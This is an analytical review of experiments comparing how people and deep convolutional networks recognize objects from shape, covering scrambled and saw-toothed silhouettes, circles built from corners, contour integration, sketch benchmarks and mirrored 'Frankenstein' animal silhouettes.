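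Lonnqvist and colleagues tested 621 of the models by translating their own ImageNet labels into the 12 categories. They also tested all 1,038 by training new output layers on 120 broken pictures of other objects at each level. They then fitted curves in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of elements. The table gives approximate values from these curves for people and for the ready-made models. Guessing would score 8%.

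| Elements present | People | Models with their own labels | Models with a new output layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With very few elements, people do no better than models with a new output layer, but they gain more as elements are added. People gain about 60 points between the sparsest and the fullest pictures, while the models gain about 20. The new output layer helps a great deal, as retraining did for Singer and colleagues, but a large gap remains, even though the models had training on broken pictures and no time limit for processing each one.

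People scored close to the maximum on unbroken contours, and Lonnqvist and colleagues report that most models did too. This can't be true of every kind of model using its own labels, since the ResNets averaged only 12% across all conditions, including photographs. Changing the background from black to red made no difference to a small group of models, so an unfamiliar colour probably wasn't the main problem.

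The models' scores varied widely, and training set size predicted them better than anything else. For models with a new output layer, the correlation was 0.81, which corresponds to about two thirds of the variation. Computation per image correlated more weakly with scores (0.33), and architecture mattered relatively little. Among models trained only on the standard ImageNet set, convolutional networks averaged 32% and vision transformers, which can compare distant parts of an image directly, averaged 31%. Only models trained on around five billion images came near human scores. A 2024 version of GPT-4o was almost indistinguishable from people without any retraining.

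Lonnqvist and colleagues think that large training sets teach models to integrate contours. Their main evidence comes from comparing pictures made of dashes with pictures made of dots. Dashes show which way the contour runs, so they should be easier for an observer who joins the elements into a line. Both people and models did better with dashes, though the models' margin was smaller on average. It was larger in models trained on more images and in models with better overall scores. When the team trained small networks on ImageNet photographs together with broken versions of them, the networks improved on broken pictures and became slightly worse at photographs. Training on unbroken contours had almost no effect.

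The variety of the training images is a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect of training-set size. Collections of billions of images from the web almost certainly include many drawings, logos and dotted figures, while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. Outline drawings are therefore less of a domain shift for a model trained on the larger collection. Size and variety increase together across these models, so the correlation can't separate their effects.

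A network that joins dashes into a line may still not use global shape, because it could treat the restored curve as one more local contour feature. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) describes a model that kept filling in a missing stretch of contour as the experimenters broke up more of the surrounding contour, as long as the pieces next to the gap stayed the same. The failures on broken pictures therefore show that most networks are bad at recovering contours, but don't show how they use the contours they recover.

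### Sketch recognition in 2025 and 2026

Recent networks recognize drawings far better than VGG-19 did. The usual test is ImageNet-Sketch. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for several large networks whose output layer was trained only on ImageNet photographs. DINOv3's first choice was correct for 71.3% of the drawings, compared with 88.4% of photographs. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 65.4% on the drawings. SigLIP 2 and PEcore, which were trained on images with captions, scored 71.8% and 71.9%.

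Training on photographs can still harm the recognition of drawings. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports this effect in a version of CLIP, an earlier network that learned from captioned images. Further training on ImageNet photographs raised its score on those photographs from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered its score on ImageNet-Sketch from 48.3% to 45.1%. Singer and colleagues had found the same tendency inside VGG-16, where training on photographs made the late layers' responses to photographs and drawings less alike.

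Scores are lower on rougher drawings. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), a simple classifier on top of a vision transformer with 307 million parameters reached 45.1% on a set of sketches and 43.5% on Quickdraw, a collection of doodles. Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025), in *O3SLM*, found that vision-language models struggled to understand hand-drawn sketches, for instance when asked to find or count the sketched object in a photograph. They attribute this to a shortage of training data that combines sketches, photographs and text, and their own model did substantially better after training on such data.

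None of these tests repeats the 2018 experiment. Most pictures in ImageNet-Sketch contain much more detail than a bounding contour, and the large networks had probably seen many drawings during training. A score of 71% is strong evidence that a network can recognize objects without colour or natural texture, but much weaker evidence that it uses global shape.

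## Scrambled parts and saw-toothed edges

In the last experiment of their 2018 paper, Baker and colleagues tested the local contour feature hypothesis directly by scrambling the parts of six silhouettes and, separately, roughening their edges.

### Six silhouettes, altered in two ways

The experiment used silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. Two came from the earlier set of 40, and four were new. VGG-19 placed the correct label in its top five for all six. Baker and colleagues left out AlexNet because it had done worse in the earlier experiments.

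For the first test, they made part-scrambled silhouettes by cutting up each figure and rejoining the parts in a different arrangement, which left most of the edge within each part unchanged. For the second test, they added jagged teeth along the whole bounding contour of the intact figures. Every part kept its place and approximate size but lost its smooth curves and straight runs.

Ten students saw the scrambled figures mixed in with 24 intact silhouettes of other objects. Each figure appeared for one second, and the student then wrote down what it was. They then went through all 30 figures again with no time limit. Ten other students did the same with the saw-toothed figures in place of the scrambled ones.

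| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, one second | People, no time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scrambled parts | 5 of 6 | 23.33% | 36.67% |
| Saw-toothed edge | 0 of 6 | 91.67% | 96.67% |
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 96.67% (24 other objects) | 94.8% (24 other objects) |

The paper's abstract gives human accuracy on the scrambled objects as 28%, which matches neither figure in the text. At one second, the paper's results for the individual objects were 40% for the camel, microphone and violin, 20% for the warplane and shirt, and 10% for the hammer. These average 28.3%, which agrees with the abstract, so the 23.33% figure is probably a mistake. The difference is three of the 60 answers and doesn't affect the conclusion.

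VGG-19 missed only one of the scrambled figures, the shirt, for which its top five labels included "suit", "bulletproof vest" and "sweatshirt". For the saw-toothed figures, it often predicted dog breeds, such as poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers.

Without a time limit, the students did better on the scrambled figures, mainly because their accuracy on the violin rose from 40% to 80%. Their accuracy on the hammer fell from 10% to 0%. They were also seeing the figures for the second time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the extra time.

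### The probability ratios

A top-five count ignores how much probability the correct label received, so Baker and colleagues also compared the average probability of the correct label across the three versions. It was 2.26 times higher for the intact figures than for the scrambled ones, and 58.73 times higher than for the saw-toothed ones. It was 26.0 times higher for the scrambled figures than for the saw-toothed ones.

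The last ratio follows from the other two (58.73 / 2.26 = 26.0), so it isn't further evidence. Since the intact figures can't have averaged more than 100%, the ratios mean that the scrambled figures averaged at most about 44% and the saw-toothed figures at most about 1.7%.

The average over six objects doesn't show how the probability changed for each one. It might have roughly halved for every scrambled object, or it might have stayed the same for three and almost vanished for the others. The top-five count doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a label can rank in the top five with very little probability. The glass shark's correct label, for example, had ranked fourth with 2.58%.

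When the figures were scrambled, one label dropped out of the top five and the average probability fell by more than half, so the abstract overstates the result in saying that the networks gave them the same labels as ordinary shapes. VGG-19 may have relied slightly on the arrangement of the parts, or the cuts may have removed some of the local features it needed. Baker and colleagues say that scrambling "undoubtedly" disrupted some of these features.

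### Why the opposite effects matter

Either test would be fairly weak by itself. If Baker and colleagues had only scrambled the figures, a critic could say the scrambling was too mild to matter. If they had only added saw-toothed edges, they would have shown just one more failure on an unfamiliar kind of picture, by a network that had already failed on outlines and on most white silhouettes.

The two tests together rule out both replies. People did far worse on the scrambled figures, while VGG-19 did far worse on the saw-toothed ones. If the alterations differed only in how much they damaged the pictures, and people and networks both got worse as damage increased, both would have found the same set harder. The two must therefore rely on different information, or at least weight it differently. The scrambling was not mild, because it lowered people's accuracy by about 60 to 70 percentage points.

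Domain shift in general can't explain the result either. The scrambled and saw-toothed camels both don't look much like training photographs, so a network that was weak on unfamiliar pictures in general should have failed on both. The network could still have a specific weakness on jagged edges.

The sizes of the two effects are harder to interpret. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a loss of accuracy depends both on how much a network relies on a cue and on how much category information the alteration removes. The study compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with grid distortion, which suppresses shape, at levels that reduced the separation between categories by similar amounts. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blurring than under grid distortion, which suggests that they relied more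 on texture. Without the matching, the comparison had suggested that they relied more on shape.

Nobody has matched the scrambling and the saw-teeth in this way. Coarser teeth or gentler scrambling would have changed the ratio of 26.0, so it doesn't measure how much more VGG-19 relies on local contours than on global shape. This problem affects the reversal between people and the network less, since both were tested on the same pictures.

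### Six objects and one network

Baker and colleagues chose silhouettes that VGG-19 already recognized, which made sense because testing whether an alteration disrupts recognition requires figures the network can recognize to begin with. This choice can't explain why the network also recognized the scrambled versions, because figures picked for their high scores should, if anything, tend to score lower after any change.

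The choice of objects limits how far the result generalizes. VGG-19 had failed on half of the original 40 silhouettes, and the ones it recognized may have had unusually distinctive pieces. Five of the six objects here are artifacts, which VGG-19 had recognized more often. The sixth is a camel, whose hump distinguishes it from most other animals.

The comparison also rests on only six objects. VGG-19 recognized five of them when scrambled but not when saw-toothed. If the two alterations were equally harmful, all five would favor the same alteration by chance one time in 16. If we treat the six as a random sample of the silhouettes VGG-19 can recognize, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100% on scrambled figures, and from zero to about 46% on saw-toothed ones. The probability ratios strengthen the case for a real difference, but they come from the same six objects.

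Resolving this requires more objects and more networks. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* repeats the experiment with more of both, using 685 images. AlexNet and VGG-19 did no better than chance on roughened silhouettes, but GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and three other networks scored above chance.

### One answer for people and five for the network

The students and VGG-19 also had different tasks. Each student gave one answer in their own words, while VGG-19 ranked 1,000 fixed labels, which always included the correct one, and got credit if that label ranked in the top five.

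Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that such differences can make two systems look less alike than they are. A system's competence is what it knows or can work out internally, and its performance is what it does on a particular test. Firestone's example is Michelangelo's *David*, which one person might call "man" and another "marble" even though they see it in much the same way. If each gave a list of answers, the lists would probably overlap.

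Something similar may have happened with the scrambled figures. One student said of the violin, "I see some pieces of a broken guitar", and had evidently recognized a good deal from the parts. All the students pointed out that the scrambled figures weren't real examples of the objects, and some who recognized the parts may have been reluctant to write the object's name. VGG-19 couldn't give an answer like that student's because it has no label for "pieces of a violin". The students also saw the scrambled figures among 24 ordinary ones, so they had little reason to look for rearranged parts.

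Zhou and Firestone showed people patterns of visual noise that networks confidently label as objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people chose among the networks' own labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. Firestone concludes that some of the networks' strange answers may come from having to choose the best label on a fixed list. Students who could choose from a list, or make five guesses, would probably have named many more of the scrambled objects, so the human scores of 23% and 37% probably underestimate how well people can identify an object from its loose parts.

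This objection doesn't apply to the saw-toothed figures. The students had the stricter test and still named over 90% of the objects, while VGG-19 was allowed five guesses per object and got none right. The lenient scoring also can't explain why VGG-19 performed differently on the two sets, because Baker and colleagues scored its answers the same way on both.

The students' comments are also evidence that people notice arrangement, even when they can identify the parts. VGG-19 gave the intact figures more than twice the probability it gave the scrambled ones. To compare people and the network more directly, an experimenter could ask people to rate how good an example of a camel each figure is, and check whether scrambling lowers their ratings much more than it lowers the network's probabilities.

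### How much of the object stayed together

Scrambling left fairly large parts whole, so the features within each part kept their arrangement. If the head of a hammer stays in one piece, for example, the claw keeps its position relative to the striking face. A network could recognize the head from that arrangement and ignore where the handle is.

The scrambled figures show that VGG-19 can often recognize an object without the correct arrangement of its large parts, but not how small a piece it needs. Baker and colleagues conclude that the network relies on "highly local parts of the contour", but a network that recognized whole heads, necks and wings would also have passed the scrambling test. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would have to cut the same objects into smaller and smaller pieces and find the size at which recognition fails.

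The saw-teeth provide some evidence that smaller features matter, because they changed the edge of each part without moving the part or altering its overall form. A network that recognized a neck or a wing by its coarse outline should still have recognized it with the teeth added. But the teeth also introduced a strong pattern, which weakens this evidence.

### Teeth that look like fur

Baker and colleagues suggest that VGG-19 answered "poodle" because the teeth resemble the edge of a curly-haired animal. They reasonably take these answers as further evidence that the network uses local features. But the teeth may have caused the errors by adding evidence for dogs rather than by removing evidence for the correct object.

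The formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities makes this possible. It raises *e* to the power of each label's score, then divides each result by the sum of all of them, so the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose an intact camel gives the "camel" label a score of 6, which adds about 403 to the sum, and all the other labels together add 100. The probability of "camel" is then 403 divided by 503, or about 80%.

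Suppose that the teeth leave the camel's score at 6 but raise the scores of five dog breeds to 9. Each breed contributes about 8,100, so the probability of "camel" falls about 80-fold, to about 1%, and the label comes sixth. The picture would count as a failure even though the network had lost none of its evidence for a camel.

These numbers are invented. Dog categories alone probably don't explain the correct label's low rank, which averaged about 96th for the saw-toothed figures. If they did, about 95 of ImageNet's 120 dog categories, including smooth-haired ones, would have had to outrank the correct label. The teeth probably both removed useful features and added misleading ones.

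Burgert and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own experiments. Shuffling the patches of a photograph is meant to suppress shape, but some shape cues survive. Like most alterations that remove something from an image, shuffling also adds something, in this case block-like structures that may affect a network.

The size of the teeth probably matters as well, and Baker and colleagues tested only one kind of saw-tooth. In their 2020 experiments with circles and squares built from small elements, networks classified by overall shape only when the elements were very small. Finer teeth might therefore have left VGG-19 able to recognize some of the figures, while very coarse ones would have made them unrecognizable to people too. A useful follow-up would vary the size of the teeth and also test other changes to the edge, such as gentle waves, which look less like fur. If VGG-19 failed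 on all of them, the resemblance to fur would be a much less likely explanation.

### Whether networks have "no access" to global shape

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that VGG-19 relies far more than people do on pieces of contour when classifying these silhouettes. Baker and colleagues go further in their abstract, writing that networks "have no access to global object shapes". But a network that used the arrangement of the pieces to some extent could have produced the same results.

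The invented camel scored 12 points for its fragments and 12 for the positions of its parts. If a classifier takes 80% of its score from the fragments and 20% from the positions, the intact camel still scores 12, the scrambled one 9.6 and the roughened one 2.4. If the threshold for "camel" is nine points, the classifier will recognize the scrambled camel and miss the roughened one, as VGG-19 did. Scrambling also lowers the classifier's score somewhat, just as it lowered VGG-19's average probability. This classifier has access to the arrangement of the parts but gives it little weight.

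The correct labels' average rank of 96 also shows that the teeth didn't remove everything VGG-19 could use, because six random ranks would average 96 or better less than once in 10,000 times. The average rank was worse for both the glass figurines and the outlines.

What remained may not have been global shape. Any black figure on white may make certain labels more likely, perhaps including "microphone", and some local features may have been left between the teeth. Scrambling the saw-toothed figures as well would test this. If the correct labels then fell much further down the list, the network had probably been using the arrangement of the parts, but if they stayed near 96th, it had been using something else.

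The network's failure on the saw-toothed figures is also poor evidence that it had "no access" to global shape. Plain silhouettes removed the competing texture, but the saw-teeth added another competing cue, so the network may have held information about global shape without using it to classify the figures.

Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) claim "no sensitivity to global object shape" in the abstract of *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, but "little or no sensitivity" in the text. The weaker claim fits Experiment 5 better.

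Baker and colleagues (2023) also suspect, on theoretical grounds, that networks lack a way to represent the relations between parts separately from the parts themselves. A square made of small green dots is a square because of how the dots are placed relative to one another, whatever their colour and wherever the figure lies in the image. But the output of a convolution depends on the particular dots.

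But they also note that the fully connected layers at the end of a network can become sensitive to relations between widely separated places in an image. VGG-19 has such layers, so its design doesn't by itself prevent it from using the arrangement of a camel's parts. Whether training led it to do so has to be tested by experiment.

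## Circles built from corners and squares built from curves

Domain shift could partly explain why AlexNet and VGG-19 failed on silhouettes, outlines and saw-toothed figures. Baker and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem by retraining the networks to tell circles from squares, then having them label circles with edges made of corners and squares with edges made of curves. A network that had learned the overall form would label a ring of corners "circle", while one that had learned only to detect curves and corners would label it "square".

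The ring of corners is still a new kind of figure for the network, but *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* points out that this shift is less drastic than the one from photographs to silhouettes. With only two labels, the network also can't give stray answers such as "envelope", but it must label every figure as a circle or a square, however little the figure resembles either.

### Two kinds of retraining

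Transfer learning retrains a trained network on a new task. Baker and colleagues replaced AlexNet's last layer, which has 1,000 outputs, with a layer that has one output for circles and one for squares. Each output is a weighted sum of the 4,096 units in the layer before it, with its own set of weights. Restricted transfer learning changes only these weights, so it tests whether training on photographs has already produced features that separate the two shapes.

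Baker and colleagues use unrestricted transfer learning, in which all the network's weights can change, to test which features the architecture could learn. The test is limited because training changes the early layers only as far as that reduces errors. If the existing features already separate circles from squares, little error remains to drive the learning of new features.

Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, ran a stricter test. They trained networks from random weights on plain grey rectangles, so shape was the only cue. VGG-19 learned to tell wide rectangles from tall ones with 98.2% accuracy, and ResNet-50 reached 75.5%.

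### Eight figures with the wrong edges

Baker and colleagues trained AlexNet on white outlines of circles and squares that varied in position and size, from little more than a point to nearly the whole image. They made 16,000 outlines and held back a fifth to check the network's progress. On the held-back outlines, AlexNet's error rate was 1.7% after restricted learning and 1.0% after unrestricted learning. All its errors were on shapes less than six pixels across, mostly squares. VGG-19, which was trained only with restricted learning and on half as many images, had an error rate of 2.3%.

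The test used eight new figures. Four were circles made of half-squares, which look like corners, and four were squares made of half-circles. Both the figures and their elements came in two sizes.

AlexNet's label matched the overall shape of only two of the eight figures, the small circles. It labelled all four squares "circle" and the two large circles "square". Restricted and unrestricted learning produced the same eight labels, almost all with a probability above 99%, and VGG-19 gave the same labels.

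Baker and colleagues think the corners on the small circles were too small for the network's filters to detect clearly, so the network treated the edge as a smooth curve. The network also labelled the small squares "circle", so its answer for small figures didn't depend on their overall form, and the two matches aren't evidence that it used form.

The four large figures are more informative because AlexNet labelled each of them according to its elements, which is hard to explain unless the elements determined the label. AlexNet still labelled ordinary squares "square" with high confidence when their corners were removed, so corners weren't the only cue, and straight edges were apparently enough.

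However, AlexNet could have classified the training images perfectly using either the overall form or the local elements, because every circle had a curved edge and every square had straight edges and corners. The experiment shows which cue AlexNet came to rely on, but it doesn't show that AlexNet was unable to learn the other.

### Correlations between layers

To see whether the earlier layers registered the overall form, Baker and colleagues recorded AlexNet's activity for four large figures: a plain circle, a plain square, a circle made of corners and a square made of curves. They then calculated how strongly each layer's responses to each pair of figures were correlated.

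In the second layer, the plain circle and the circle made of corners had the highest correlation of any pair, and the plain square and the circle made of corners had the lowest. One would expect this if the second layer represented overall form. The correlation between the two circles stayed high until the fifth layer.

But the match could also arise because two large circles in the middle of an image occupy many of the same pixels, whatever their edges are made of. Baker and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small plain circle and a small plain square, both near the top left corner. The highest correlations were now between figures of the same size, even though these differed in both form and elements. The early correlations therefore probably reflect size and position.

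In the deeper layers, from about the third to the seventh, the network's responses were most similar for the circle made of corners and the square made of curves, even though these figures share neither overall shape nor local elements. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because both have many sharp points or a similar density of detail. If so, the network was using a property other than the two the experiment was designed to separate.

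In the eighth and last layer, the correlations matched the elements. This gives no information beyond the labels, because that layer has only two units and a correlation calculated from two pairs of values is always +1 or −1.

### A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images

Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted with other textures, which made it rely more on shape when shape and texture conflicted. Baker and colleagues used unrestricted learning to retrain this network on circles and squares and test whether it was also more sensitive to overall form. It reached 97.5% accuracy on ordinary circles and squares.

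The network then labelled all eight test figures "circle". Baker and colleagues tried five more figures, and the network assigned a higher probability to "square" than to "circle" only for a rectangle and a right triangle. It classified a rhombus as a circle, and did the same for a rectangle with extra corners attached to the middle of its sides.

This result provides very little evidence about whether the network relies on local features or overall form. If a network labels everything "circle", its answer matches the overall form of the four circles and the local features of the four squares. The network may have learned a fairly strict rule for recognizing squares and labeled everything else "circle", which would be reasonable when the only other shape is a circle. That rule could use either local features or overall form.

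Baker and colleagues correctly conclude that they found no evidence that this network is sensitive to global shape. They didn't report the same test on a ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs, so we can't tell whether training on the repainted images made any difference.

### Training with stars, clouds and squiggles

In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues drew circles and squares out of stars, clouds, squiggles and straight edges. They made 1,369 circles and 1,369 squares from each kind of element, so the kind of element did not indicate the shape. AlexNet's accuracy on held-out images was 99.95% after restricted learning and 100% after unrestricted learning. VGG-19 also reached 100%.

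They then tested the networks on the same eight figures as before. The table shows AlexNet's labels.

| Test figures | Trained on plain outlines | Trained on varied elements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 large circles made of corners | both "square" | both "circle" |
| 2 small circles made of corners | both "circle" | both "circle" |
| 4 squares made of curves | all "circle" | 2 "square", 2 "circle" |
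| Labels that match the form | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

VGG-19 improved less, from two matches to four, and still labelled the large circles made of corners "square". A network that labelled everything "circle" would also get four of eight. AlexNet's six matches are better, but coin tosses would give six or more about one time in seven. The change in AlexNet's answers is more convincing than the total, because its answers changed for four figures, each time to match the figure's form.

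Restricted and unrestricted learning again gave nearly identical results. The correlations in the first seven layers hardly changed from the first experiment, even in the network whose early layers were free to change. AlexNet therefore probably already had the information it needed for its new answers after training on photographs, and the retraining gave that information more weight.

### Random directions, broken figures and a larger corner

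The third experiment tested whether AlexNet had really learned to use overall shape. All the tests used the network with unrestricted learning from the second experiment, without further training.

In the second experiment, single elements did not distinguish circles from squares, but pairs of neighbouring elements did. Neighbours differed in direction by between 12 and 60 degrees on a circle, and by either zero or 90 degrees on a square. A network could therefore classify the figure from pairs of neighbours alone. To remove this cue, Baker and colleagues placed short straight lines around a circle or a square and turned each line to a random angle.

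The paper reports an accuracy of 59.3% on 2,378 of these images and describes it as slightly above chance. But by the paper's own counts, AlexNet correctly labelled 1,350 of 1,369 circles and 59 of 1,369 squares, or 1,409 of 2,738 images, which is 51.5%. Dividing 1,409 by 2,378 gives 59.3%, so the reported total probably has two digits swapped. The lower accuracy strengthens the paper's argument.

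The network may still have been somewhat sensitive to the difference between circles and squares, even with a score close to 50%. It labelled about 97% of all the images "circle", and a bias that strong can hide some sensitivity. It labelled 59 squares but only 19 circles "square", a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Comparing the network's scores for circles and squares, instead of counting its labels, would measure this sensitivity properly.

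The failure also has more than one possible cause. Random directions remove the relation between neighbours, but they also make the edge messier. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that random directions arguably change the overall form of some figures too, particularly small ones.

For the next test, Baker and colleagues took the four figures whose labels had switched in the second experiment and broke them into separate fragments. A network that relied on the overall form should now do much worse. AlexNet gave all four the same labels as before, with probabilities of at least 96%. They also compared the scores that the network converts into probabilities, and found no reliable difference. With only four figures, though, they could have detected only a fairly large and consistent difference.

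Finally, they made a circle out of fewer, larger corners. AlexNet labelled it "square" with a probability of 84.6%, although it had labelled all the earlier circles made of corners "circle". The circle's overall size was well within the range the network had learned.

### The coarse-filter explanation

Baker and colleagues think AlexNet had learned to rely on coarser filters, which respond to longer stretches of edge. For example, suppose a circle has a radius of 90 pixels and its edge has teeth 5 pixels high. Over a stretch of 30 pixels, the circle bends away from a straight line by only about 1 pixel, so a filter of that width responds mainly to the teeth. Over 60 pixels, the circle bends by 5 pixels, so a filter that covers this length and averages out the teeth can distinguish the circle's curve from the straight side of a square.

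A network that counts gentle bends and straight runs would label the original test figures mostly by their form. It would give broken figures the same labels, because the fragments keep these features. Once the corners became too large for the filters to average out, the network would go back to classifying by corners. The network might fail on figures made of randomly turned lines because the lines don't average out into a clean edge.

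The explanation also fits the finding that restricted learning was enough. If the network already had coarse filters, ordinary training probably gave them little weight because they blur details that help classify photographs. Training in the second experiment would have raised their weight, since finer filters couldn't distinguish a circle of clouds from a square of clouds.

This is a plausible explanation, but Baker and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results for the random lines and the broken figures. Only one image, the circle with larger corners, tested a prediction made in advance. They also didn't look for the coarse filters inside the network. A direct check would be to switch off the units that respond to long, gentle bends and see whether the answers that matched the form disappear.

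Baker and colleagues' conclusion that configuration "plays no role in DCNN object recognition" (a DCNN is a deep convolutional neural network) is much broader than these tests support. The third experiment used one AlexNet, retrained on one pair of shapes. Baker and colleagues suspected that other training sets would also fail to make a network sensitive to configuration whenever local cues were enough to solve the task. They later tried training on other relations, such as whether one shape encloses another.

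They also suggested that a network might need recurrent connections, which let units influence one another repeatedly, because some recurrent networks can follow a path through separate elements. But Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) showed in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* that ordinary convolutional networks, when trained further to detect contours, can link separate edge elements much as people do, without recurrence. Linking a contour's elements is still only a step towards registering how its parts are arranged.

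### What people would answer

Baker and colleagues didn't test any people in this study, although they describe the networks as an "inversion of human performance" in their conclusion. They assert that nobody would label a square made of curves "circle" or a circle made of corners "square". This seems right for figures with many small elements, and Navon's experiments with large letters made of small ones are consistent with it. It is less obvious for the circle with a few large corners.

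Kimchi and Palmer (1982), in *Form and Texture in Hierarchically Constructed Patterns*, found that people's judgements of figures made of smaller elements depend on the number and size of those elements. In one experiment, 12 people saw a square or triangle made of smaller squares or triangles, then chose which of two other figures looked more like it. One had the same overall form but different elements, and the other had the same elements in a different form.

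People mostly chose the figure with the same elements when there were three or four large ones, and the figure with the same form when there were 36 small ones. The overall size stayed about the same, while each element shrank from about 40% of the figure's width to about 10%. AlexNet's answers changed in the same direction when the corners on the circle became smaller, so its "square" answer for the largest corners may not be very different from human perception.

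The comparison is loose, since judging similarity isn't the same as naming a shape. Kimchi and Palmer also noted that three squares make a worse triangle than three triangles do, so some people may have avoided the "same form" figure because its form wasn't really the same. But their results show that we can't assume how people would answer the last test. Baker and colleagues could have settled the question by showing their figures to a few volunteers.

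Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, did compare people and networks on the same figures. They combined seven large shapes with seven small ones to make 49 figures. For people, they measured how long it took to find one figure among copies of another, and used one divided by the search time as the distance between the two. For networks, they used the difference in activity within a layer. They then calculated an index from the average distance between figures that differed only in the large shape (*d*_global) and the average distance between figures that differed only in the small shapes (*d*_local):

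(*d*_global − *d*_local) / (*d*_global + *d*_local)

If people took half a second to find a change in the large shape and two seconds to find a change in the small shapes, the distances would be 2 and 0.5, and the index 0.6. The index was positive for people. In VGG-16 it was slightly positive in the early layers and negative in the later ones, where changing the small shapes made more difference. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets also lacked the human advantage for large shapes.

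This supports the claim that people and trained networks weight the two levels differently, and it does so without retraining or a forced choice between two labels. But a VGG-16 with random weights, which had learned nothing about shapes, had a clearly positive index. A positive index therefore doesn't require any representation of how parts are arranged, and may only reflect how much of the image changes.

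### Telling coarse filters from configuration

Circles are a poor test of whether a network relies on coarse filters or on the configuration of a shape's parts. A circle is the only closed contour with the same curvature everywhere, so a network can identify one by detecting the same gentle bend along the whole edge. Squares are a better test because rectangles, L shapes and plus signs also have straight edges and right angles, but AlexNet never had to distinguish squares from these shapes.

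A network may not need configuration even to judge a property of the whole figure. Jarvers and Neumann point out that it could tell a wide rectangle from a tall one by comparing the total horizontal and vertical contrast in the image. A rectangle 20 pixels wide and 10 high has 40 pixels of horizontal edge and 20 of vertical edge, and scattering its sides would not change these totals. VGG-19's score of 98.2% on rectangles therefore doesn't show that it detected how the sides fit together.

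A better test would use two shapes made of identical pieces. Cutting a circle into four quarter-arcs and swapping each arc with the one opposite, without rotating it, produces a four-pointed star whose sides curve inward. If small gaps separate the arcs, both figures contain the same curves in the same orientations. A network that only adds up evidence from separate arcs would give both the same score, while a person could easily tell them apart. Breaking a figure into fragments, as Baker and colleagues did, is less decisive because a broken circle still resembles a circle more than it does a square.

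A network could still pass this test using filters wide enough to cover two neighbouring arcs. A filter that covered the whole figure and responded only to a complete ring would detect the arrangement of all four arcs, at least for a ring of that size.

Resizing the whole image would help to identify a network that relies on filters of a fixed width. Enlarging a circle made of corners preserves its proportions, so a network that had learned the relations between the corners should give the same answer. A network that relied on fixed-width filters should switch to "square" once the corners became too large for the filters to average out. Baker and colleagues enlarged the corners but not the circle, which changed the proportions as well as the size in pixels.

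Another approach is to change an outline's coarse and fine structure by measured amounts. In *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024) describe an outline as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry its broad form and high frequencies its fine detail. People are much more sensitive than networks to the low frequencies. This fits the idea that ordinary training gives coarse features little weight, but it doesn't show whether a network that used them would also be sensitive to their arrangement.

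## Animal silhouettes with one half reversed

After the scrambling experiment with six silhouettes, Baker and the vision scientist James Elder (2022) tried a simpler alteration on many more figures in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They cut each animal silhouette straight across the middle, mirrored one half from left to right and rejoined the halves, calling the results Frankensteins. In *Research*, a York University news item about the study, Elder describes them as having "all the right local features, but in the wrong places".

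### One cut and a mirrored half

The set has 40 silhouettes of each of nine kinds of animal from ImageNet, according to *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running well-known psychological experiments on networks. *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials* (Samet, 2025), a master's thesis on which Baker and Elder collaborated, describes how they altered the whole silhouettes. They made a fragmented silhouette by mirroring the top half and shifting it sideways, so that the halves touched but no longer formed one body. They made a Frankenstein by moving the mirrored half back into line with the bottom half, which gave a single continuous figure.

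Suppose a horse faces left and the cut runs through its trunk. In the Frankenstein, the head faces right and sits above the hind legs, while the tail starts above the front legs. The ears, the curve of the neck and the hooves all remain. Mirroring doesn't change the length of the cut edge, so the two halves meet exactly. New corners can appear only at the two points where the outline crosses the seam, and they are slight if the chest and rump are nearly vertical there. If the cut also passes through a hanging tail or a lowered head, the pieces may not line up, and the seam adds more corners.

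Later papers differ on which half Baker and Elder mirrored. Samet and *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* both give the top half, while Doshi and colleagues give the bottom half. Samet worked with both experimenters, so the top half is probably right. The difference hardly matters, because mirroring the other half produces the mirror image of the same figure. ImageNet training usually includes random left-right flips, so a network should treat a figure and its mirror image almost alike.

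### How people and networks did

People did much worse on the fragmented silhouettes and the Frankensteins than on whole silhouettes. The networks also did worse on the fragmented silhouettes, but recognized Frankensteins about as well as whole animals.

The fragmented silhouettes are a useful control because they contain the same mirrored half as the Frankensteins, but the sideways shift exposes straight edges along the cut, which are a new local contour feature. The networks lost accuracy when these edges appeared but not when the halves only faced opposite ways, so their tolerance of Frankensteins did not extend to altered silhouettes in general.

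Baker and Elder included several networks that might have been expected to do better: CORnet, which has recurrent connections and a design based on the visual cortex, a ResNet trained on repainted images, and vision transformers. All of them treated whole animals and Frankensteins alike. According to York University, none of the networks accurately predicted people's answers trial by trial. *MindSet* reports that attempts to train networks to use the more global aspects of the images also failed. Baker and Elder speculate that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming categories, but their experiment didn't test this.

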